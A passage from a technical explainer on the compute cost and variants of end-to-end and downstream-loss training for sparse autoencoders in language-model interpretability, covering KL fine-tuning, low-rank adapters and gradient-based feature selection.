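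Each block of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, and every head computes a weight for each pair of positions. For a passage of 1,024 tokens, one block's weights are 12 × 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, or about 50 MB at four bytes each. If the code stores all these weights, six blocks and 16 passages take 4.8 GB of memory. The logits of the clean and the spliced pass add another 6.6 GB.

Memory was not an obstacle in GPT-2 small. Braun and colleagues used A100s with 80 GB, and batches that needed 40 GB or less kept the GPU fully busy. In a larger model, the stored values grow with width and depth, and the model's weights also take up more memory. To reduce memory use, one can process fewer passages at a time and add up their gradients before each update, or discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing adds roughly one more forward pass through the later blocks,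 which would raise the count before block 6 from 24 to 30.

Throughout training, the SAE also needs hardware that can run the whole language model. A local run needs such hardware only to collect the activations.

### Where a factor of 48 comes from

Karvonen gives an example in which end-to-end training needs up to 48 times as much computation to collect activations. Six SAEs sit at the middle layer of a model, and he multiplies three factors:

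- 4 for the passes, because each step needs two forward passes and a backward pass, and he counts the backward pass as two forward passes.
- 2 because the model can no longer stop at the middle layer.
- 6 because each SAE needs its own passes, while six local SAEs can share one set of activations.

Measured in full forward passes, the six local SAEs together need half a pass of computation. The six end-to-end SAEs need 4 passes each, or 24 in total, which is 48 times as much.

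The count at the start of this section is half of Karvonen's. He uses the usual rule for training a whole network, where the backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes because it also computes gradients for the weights. With frozen weights, it takes only as much as one. He also counts the spliced pass and the backward pass over the full model, although only the upper half has to run. Without these two assumptions, each SAE needs one clean pass and two half passes, which equal 2 full forward passes instead of 4, and the factor is $2 \times 2 \times 6 = 24$. His figure may still be closer to what simple code uses, since the easiest way to splice is to run the whole model again with a hook.

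The SAEs could also share the clean pass if they trained side by side on the same text. Each would still need its own spliced and backward pass, so the total would be $1 + 6 \times 1 = 7$ full passes, or 14 times the computation of local training. All six SAEs would have to fit in memory at once.

These factors leave out the computation for the SAEs themselves, so none of them is a ratio of training times. Karvonen notes that the amount of computation actually saved depends on the size of the SAE relative to the language model. For six SAEs as wide as those of Braun and colleagues, placed before block 6 of GPT-2 small, the local runs need 6 shared block passes and 25 more for each SAE, or 156 in total. The splice runs need about 392, including the unembedding, which is only 2.5 times as much.

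The extra computation adds up because SAE research involves many training runs. Braun and colleagues trained each kind of SAE at many sparsity settings, and the downstream term adds another coefficient to tune. They did much of their design work on TinyStories-1M because of time and cost. They also cite computational feasibility as their reason for not running significance tests across seeds.

### Larger models, narrower dictionaries

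The same formula shows what to expect in other models. The table applies it to an SAE at the middle layer of GPT-2 small and of an imaginary model with 48 blocks, a residual stream of 6,144 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The last column assumes six SAEs, where the local ones share their activations and the others share nothing:

| Model | Dictionary relative to activation | Cost ratio, one SAE | Cost ratio, six SAEs |
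| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 60 times as wide | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 16 times as wide | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| 48 blocks | 60 times as wide | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 48 blocks | 16 times as wide | 3.5 | 10.0 |

A wide dictionary brings the ratio closer to 1 because it adds computation to both methods. In a deeper model, the SAE is a smaller part of the total, so the ratio for a single SAE approaches the original count. That count depends only on the relative depth of the site. It is 16 a sixth of the way through the model, 4 in the middle and 1.6 at five sixths. The moderate slowdown in GPT-2 small is therefore partly due to the very wide dictionary, and the slowdown is probably larger for an early layer of a large model.

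The last row is consistent with Karvonen's statement that avoiding full end-to-end training can save more than 90% of the time for larger models when local runs stop the model early and share activations. His own runs did neither. A mostly local run, with KL-plus-local training for only the last 5% of the text, took about half as long as KL-plus-local training throughout. If training on the combined loss takes $r$ times as long as local training on the same text, then $0.95 + 0.05r = 0.5r$, so $r$ is about 2.1. He points out that stopping the model early during the local part could have halved the computation needed to collect activations.

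The count treats all multiplications alike, so it is only a guide. With a TopK encoder, for example, efficient code can skip the inactive features in the decoder and the backward pass. This reduces the SAE's computation and raises the ratio.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) reports that training ordinary SAEs on one A100 took 2.1 hours for GPT-2 Large, 4.8 hours for Pythia-1B and 8.2 hours for Gemma-2-2B. With three times the computation, the Gemma-2-2B run would take about a day. That is practical for one SAE, but much less so for a set that covers every layer at several sparsity levels.

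### Would a local SAE catch up with the same computation?

If splice training uses two to three times as much computation, the local SAE should get the extra computation too in a fair comparison. Braun and colleagues tried this with SAEs placed before block 6, and neither twice as much text nor a larger dictionary noticeably improved the local SAE.

The computation wasn't quite matched. Doubling the text should take a local run to about 9 and a half hours, and the larger dictionary to a little over 7 by the count, compared with 11 hours and 24 minutes for the SAE with the downstream term. They also didn't combine the two changes or repeat the test before block 2, where the difference in training time is largest. But this hardly weakens the result, because the local SAE had stopped improving well before it had trained that long. Fifty thousand passages were clearly too few, but 200,000, 400,000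 and 800,000 gave nearly the same curve. Another two hours of training is unlikely to close a gap of more than a factor of two in the loss increase.

The test kept the local SAE's ReLU encoder, however, and switching to TopK would cost very little extra computation.

A local SAE could stop training at 200,000 passages, after about 2 hours and 20 minutes, and lose almost nothing. The other SAEs benefited more from additional text. The pure end-to-end SAE kept improving up to 800,000 passages, which took about 23 hours, although the gains in the trade-off between L0 and loss became smaller. The SAE with the downstream term improved until 400,000 passages and then levelled off. If each method trains only for as long as it still benefits, an SAE placed before block 6 takes nearly five times as long to train with the downstream term as a local SAE does, compared with 2.4 times as long when both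 train on the same amount of text.

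## Can the same gain be had more cheaply?

The training times so far are for methods that run the later blocks throughout training. Karvonen trains an SAE on local error for most of the text and runs the later blocks only for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of the tokens in a typical training run. Other researchers either keep the SAE fixed and adjust the language model, or use the gradient of the model's loss to choose which features stay active.

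### A short fine-tune at the end

During the last 25 million tokens, Karvonen uses the KL-plus-local loss described earlier, in which a factor $\alpha$ makes the two terms equally large in every batch. Write $E$ for the local error and $D$ for the KL divergence, so that $\alpha = E/D$. Since backpropagation treats $\alpha$ as a constant, the gradient of the loss is

$$\tfrac12 \nabla E + \tfrac12 \frac{E}{D} \nabla D = \frac{E}{2}\, \nabla (\ln E + \ln D).$$

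(This rewriting isn't in the paper.) The balancing therefore gives a 1% reduction in the KL divergence the same weight as a 1% reduction in the local error.

With the earlier values, the local error is 20, the KL divergence is 0.05, and $\alpha$ is 400. Suppose a change to the decoder would raise the local error by 5%, to 21, and cut the KL divergence by 10%, to 0.045. At the same $\alpha$, the loss falls from $\tfrac12(20 + 20) = 20$ to $\tfrac12(21 + 18) = 19.5$, so training favors the change. If the next batch has these new errors, $\alpha$ rises to 467 and the loss is 21. The loss can therefore rise even when the SAE improves as measured at fixed $\alpha$, so one has to track the KL divergence separately.

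With an L1 penalty carried over from local training, L0 drifted somewhat. Karvonen corrected this by raising the penalty by 0.1% at each step when too many features were active and lowering it by 0.1% when too few were.

The fine-tune removed 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy increase, so an SAE that raised the loss by 0.10 would then raise it by 0.05 to 0.08. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 million tokens in total and 40, 80 or 160 active features, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat SAEs trained on both terms throughout, and took about half as long to train. The comparison may understate the method's benefit because every SAE trained on unshuffled text in the same order, whereas the long local stage could normally use shuffled activations.

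With only 20 active features, the fine-tuned SAE did worse than the one trained on both terms throughout, and it hadn't converged. Karvonen suggests more data or a different learning rate. Another possibility is that the choice of features matters more when so few are active, and a short fine-tune can adjust existing features more easily than find new ones.

Others have since adopted the method. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a large collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025. They fine-tuned a select few with a weighted version of the loss,

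$$L = \frac{E + \alpha \beta D}{1 + \beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the importance of the KL divergence relative to the local error, and is not the downstream coefficient of Braun and colleagues. Setting it to 1 gives Karvonen's loss, and at 3 the KL divergence makes up three quarters of the total. McDougall and colleagues call the results end-to-end SAEs and credit the method to both earlier papers, but their loss doesn't compare activations at later layers.

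### Mixed results for the features

Karvonen also fine-tuned existing SAEs from the SAEBench collection for 15 million tokens and scored them again. For ReLU SAEs, scores improved substantially on RAVEL and on sparse probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept, but got notably worse on spurious correlation removal. Scores for TopK SAEs changed less. They improved on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but got worse on RAVEL and on unlearning, which tests whether suppressing features removes knowledge of a subject.

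Two of these measures depend on how many features one switches off. With the best number for each SAE, the TopK SAEs' gains were larger, but the ReLU SAEs still got worse on both measures.

Karvonen offers two explanations for why the ReLU SAEs changed more. These SAEs reconstruct less accurately to begin with, so they have more room to improve, and they have shrinkage, which training on the model's predictions might correct. Either could explain the gains on RAVEL, which puts the edited activation back into the model, but neither explains why spurious correlation removal got worse.

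Even the pattern for TopK SAEs isn't consistent. In the 500-million-token runs, which also used TopK encoders, the fine-tune slightly lowered the scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. These scores are therefore no reason to use or avoid the fine-tune. They do indicate that fine-tuning differs from training on both terms throughout, which produced notably lower scores on several of the tests at a similar cross-entropy.

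In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) applied KL fine-tuning to transcoders with an added linear path from input to output. They write that it "can improve performance" when the transcoder replaces part of the model. On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the sparse probing scores of their ordinary transcoders changed little at the four layers tested, going from 69.4 to 69.1, 60.3 to 60.4, 64.7 to 66.4 and 74.7 to 74.5.

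### Adapting the model to the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Matthew Chen, Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark freeze the SAE and train small additions to the language model around it. For a weight matrix $W$, they add the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

$$Wx + ABx,$$

where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank of the update. A full update to a 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while a rank-2 update has 3,072 and can change the output only along two directions. The training loss is the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE spliced in.

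On Google's published Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2 models, 15 million tokens of this training removed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy increase. The remaining increases were between 0.01 and 0.17. The method removed a larger share of the increase in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues also measured how long different methods took to reach a given cross-entropy. They compared an adapted model around a local TopK SAE with a TopK SAE trained only on the KL divergence. Each SAE had 64 active features:

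| Model | Cross-entropy reached | Local SAE plus adapters | Local SAE alone | End-to-end SAE | Speed-up over end-to-end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 h | 59 h | 37 h | 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 h | not reached | 243 h | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 h | not reached | 96 h | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 h | not reached | 156 h | 2 |

The speed-up depends heavily on the target loss. Chen and colleagues adapted the model only at every tenth of the SAE's training, so the 12 hours in both Gemma rows is probably the first point they measured. On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a loss of 2.67, which the adapted model never did. Chen and colleagues also didn't tune the learning rate of the end-to-end SAEs, which hadn't converged after more than a week. The table is good evidence that adapters reach a moderate loss sooner, but weaker evidence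 about the best loss each method can reach.

Karvonen compared fine-tuning the SAE with training adapters on Gemma-2-2B, using 25 million tokens for each. Fine-tuning was slightly better than adapting every layer of the model, and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. But his adapters had rank 16, while Chen and colleagues used rank 64 for the timings above. They found that a higher rank reliably lowers the loss, so the small advantage over adapting every layer might disappear at a higher rank.

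Adapters are more clearly useful when several SAEs are in the model at once, because the errors compound. With three SAEs spliced into Llama-3.1-8B, adapters reduced the total cross-entropy from 3.55 to 2.45, which is lower than with a single SAE and no adapters. With seven SAEs, they reduced it from 7.83 to 2.78.

### Which model does the SAE then explain?

An adapter changes the model that the SAE was supposed to explain. Suppose the activation is $(10, 1)$ and the next block adds three times the second number to the stream. If the SAE returns $(10, 0.5)$, the block adds 1.5 instead of 3. An adapter can correct the output by doubling the block's weight from 3 to 6. But someone who studied the adapted block would conclude that it multiplies by 6, and the SAE would still represent the second number at half its strength.

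Chen and colleagues accept that some applications can't allow a changed model, but argue that anyone who splices in an SAE is already working with an altered model, and that the adapters bring it closer to the original. They also measured the activations after the splice on 500,000 tokens. The adapters slightly decreased the distance to the original model's activations and slightly increased the cosine similarity, even though they train on the KL divergence alone. Training on that loss alone made the later activations drift in the end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues. The frozen SAE had already learned to copy the activation, which probably prevents most of the drift.

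The adapted models also work normally without an SAE. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3 before adaptation and 50.0 after. The 9-billion-parameter model went from 70.0 to 68.8, and the 27-billion one from 72.1 to 72.7. So the changes to the weights are probably much milder than the doubling in the example.

This defence is reasonable if the goal is a working model whose activations all pass through an SAE, but less convincing if the goal is to explain the original model, because the adapters can compensate for information the features represent badly. Chen and colleagues haven't yet shown that adapters help find more faithful circuits.

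Their SAEBench results show the difficulty. With adapters on all layers, the best score rose from 0.448 to 0.526 on spurious correlation removal and from 0.372 to 0.412 on targeted probe perturbation. The SAE was the same with and without the adapters, and neither test runs the blocks after it, so the scores can only have improved because adapters before the SAE changed its input activations. The adapted model may have become easier to describe, but the SAE doesn't describe the original model any better.

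### Why the gains don't add up

In the example where the block adds 1.5 instead of 3, one can correct the error by doubling the feature's strength in the decoder, inserting a small layer after the SAE that doubles the second number, or doubling the block's weight. Any one of these corrects the whole error, so the other two are then unnecessary.

Trained SAEs behave in much the same way. Karvonen placed either a low-rank linear layer or a small MLP after a TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Each achieved about 60% of the cross-entropy improvement from fine-tuning the SAE. When he trained the extra layer on top of an already fine-tuned SAE, it added almost nothing, which suggests that the layer and fine-tuning correct mostly the same error.

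Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on local error share an easily correctable source of error. Overlapping gains alone don't prove this, because the methods might instead face the same limit. If the active features carry no information about some property, no later correction can restore it, so every method would stop improving at about the same loss.

Two other results are better evidence that the correction itself is simple. Karvonen trained a low-rank update to the SAE's own weights and found that rank 2 gives more than half of the full fine-tuning gain. For a decoder with 46,080 features and 768 numbers per feature, a rank-2 update has about 94,000 entries, compared with 35 million in the decoder. The update can depend on every feature, but it can shift the reconstruction along only two directions. When Chen and colleagues adapted only the first layer after the SAE, they got 88% as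 much improvement as when they adapted all the layers after the SAE.

However, only part of the damage is this easy to correct. If fine-tuning removes 20% to 50% of the cross-entropy increase, half of that gain is 10% to 25% of the increase. Even after the full fine-tune, at least half of the increase remains. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* also suggests that the damage has more than one source. It splits the SAE's error into a linear function of the activation and a remainder, and both parts raise the cross-entropy roughly in proportion to their size.

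Nobody has identified the simple part. Shrinkage is an obvious candidate for ReLU SAEs, but the rank-2 experiment used a TopK SAE, and Gao and colleagues found no shrinkage in the TopK SAEs they tested.

### Comparing only the next block

A cheaper version of the downstream reconstruction loss would stop the spliced pass after one block and compare the activations there. If the SAE sits before block $l$, the clean pass needs $l + 1$ blocks, the spliced pass one, and the backward pass one. The block count per token for GPT-2 small is then:

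| SAE before block | Local training | Next block only | Full splice training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 16 |

Each further block in the comparison adds the equivalent of three block passes. Braun and colleagues' SAE takes as much computation as 25 block passes, so for an SAE placed before block 6, next-block training would need only about 10% more computation than local training. One could also store the clean activations before and after the block and keep just that block in memory. Training would still need whole passages rather than separate tokens, because the block includes attention.

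The loss would give extra weight to errors that the next block amplifies, but not to those that only later blocks amplify. In the earlier example with three numbers $(u, w, o)$, one block adds $2u$ to $o$ and the next adds $4w$. If an SAE is trained on the next block alone, an error of 0.5 in $w$ adds only 0.25 to its loss, the same as the local squared error. After the second block the squared distance is 4.25, because $o$ is then also off by 2.

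Braun and colleagues didn't test this proposal, and there seem to be no published tests by others. When a reader asked about comparing only the next layer or the next few, one of the team replied that such changes would very likely give similar performance.

Adapting one layer achieves 88% of the gain, but those adapters were trained on the KL divergence at the output, so every later block still contributed to their gradient. The result concerns where to make the correction and doesn't directly support the proposal.

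### Letting gradients choose the features

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients without a spliced pass. In GPT-2, they found that the direction of a perturbation can change its effect on the loss by up to three orders of magnitude, even when its length stays the same. The gradient of the loss predicted the effect better than the length did, especially for small perturbations and in later layers.

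Their gradient SAE still trains on local error, but it has a different rule for choosing the $k$ active features. An ordinary TopK encoder ranks features by their activation $z_i$. The gradient SAE ranks them by

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\, \lvert d_i \cdot g \rvert,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction and $g$ is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation. (This $\beta$ is a third coefficient with the same letter, which they set to 100,000.) The second term is an estimate of how much the loss would change if one removed the feature. Suppose one feature has an activation of 3 and a $\lvert d_i \cdot g \rvert$ of 0.00001, and another has 2 and 0.00003. Their scores are $3 + 3 = 6$ and $2 + 6 = 8$, so with room for only one feature, TopK would keep the first and the gradient SAE the second.

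On GPT-2 small, the gradient SAEs had about the same local error as TopK SAEs but increased the cross-entropy slightly less, mainly when many features were active. With 32 active features, 34% of the gradient SAEs' features were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. The biggest difference appeared when Olmo and colleagues added single feature directions to the activation. On average, directions from gradient SAEs raised the probability of the tokens they point towards more than five times as much as directions from TopK SAEs did. Three human raters found the two kinds of SAE about equally interpretable.

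The improvement in cross-entropy needs some caution, because $g$ depends on the token that actually came next. The encoder therefore chooses features partly using that token, which the language model doesn't have when predicting it. This alone could lower the spliced model's loss. Olmo and colleagues don't list it among their limitations.

*ScopeSAE* raises the same concern. It uses a similar gradient to choose the layer at which to splice for each token, and its main experiments compute this gradient from the actual next token. *ScopeSAE* points out that the choice of layer therefore depends on the next token, even though the activation entering the SAE depends only on earlier text. This might partly explain the surprising result that its splice lowers the cross-entropy below the clean model's.

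### Weighting the local error

Another option is to include the gradient in the loss, which then penalizes errors more heavily in directions the model is sensitive to. Olmo and colleagues write that using gradients in the loss "tends to be unstable and expensive", but they don't report the experiment in detail.

In principle, one stored gradient per token could be enough. Draw the next token at random from the clean model's own predictions instead of using the one in the text, and let $g$ be the gradient of its negative log-probability. For small errors, the quadratic approximation from earlier then gives

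$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[(g \cdot \varepsilon)^2\right],$$

where the average is over the random draws. (This is a standard property of the Fisher matrix and doesn't come from the SAE papers discussed here.) In the earlier example with two equally likely tokens, whose logit difference follows the second number, $g$ is $(0, 0.5)$ or $(0, -0.5)$. The error $(0, 1)$ gives $\tfrac12 \times 0.25 = 0.125$, and the error $(0.5, 0)$ gives zero. Both match the KL divergences calculated there.

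The gradients depend only on the language model and the text, so one could compute them once and reuse them for many SAEs. But a single draw constrains the error in only one direction out of 768, which makes the training signal noisy. The approximation also fails for large errors, and treating each position separately ignores how errors at several positions combine through attention.

A related proposal uses the Jacobians $A_k$ from the splice to the later layers. Averaging $A_k^\top A_k$ over layers and text gives a fixed matrix $M$, and the loss for a reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is then $\varepsilon^\top M \varepsilon$. This approximates the downstream reconstruction loss rather than the KL divergence. Minimizing it is equivalent to ordinary local training on linearly transformed activations, so each step would need almost no extra compute. However, because $M$ is fixed, the loss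 would not capture how sensitivity varies with context.

Neither loss seems to have published results. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sounds similar, but its loss makes the computation between two sets of features sparse and doesn't weight the reconstruction error.

### Fine-tuning on the downstream loss itself

Nobody seems to have published a locally trained SAE fine-tuned on the downstream reconstruction loss. When asked about it, a co-author of the original paper expected that mixing local training with the end-to-end-plus-downstream loss would greatly reduce training time, but said this hadn't been their focus.

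Compute is unlikely to be the obstacle, because the downstream term adds very little when training already runs the later blocks, as in a KL-plus-local fine-tune. One could take Karvonen's procedure, replace the local error with the downstream term, and use the per-batch balancing to set its weight.

Such a run might bring the later activations closer to the originals than the KL-plus-local fine-tune does, because it would more heavily penalize the errors that later blocks amplify. It probably wouldn't reproduce the smaller, different dictionary that Braun and colleagues found, because it would start from the local SAE's features and have only a few percent of the training text to change them.
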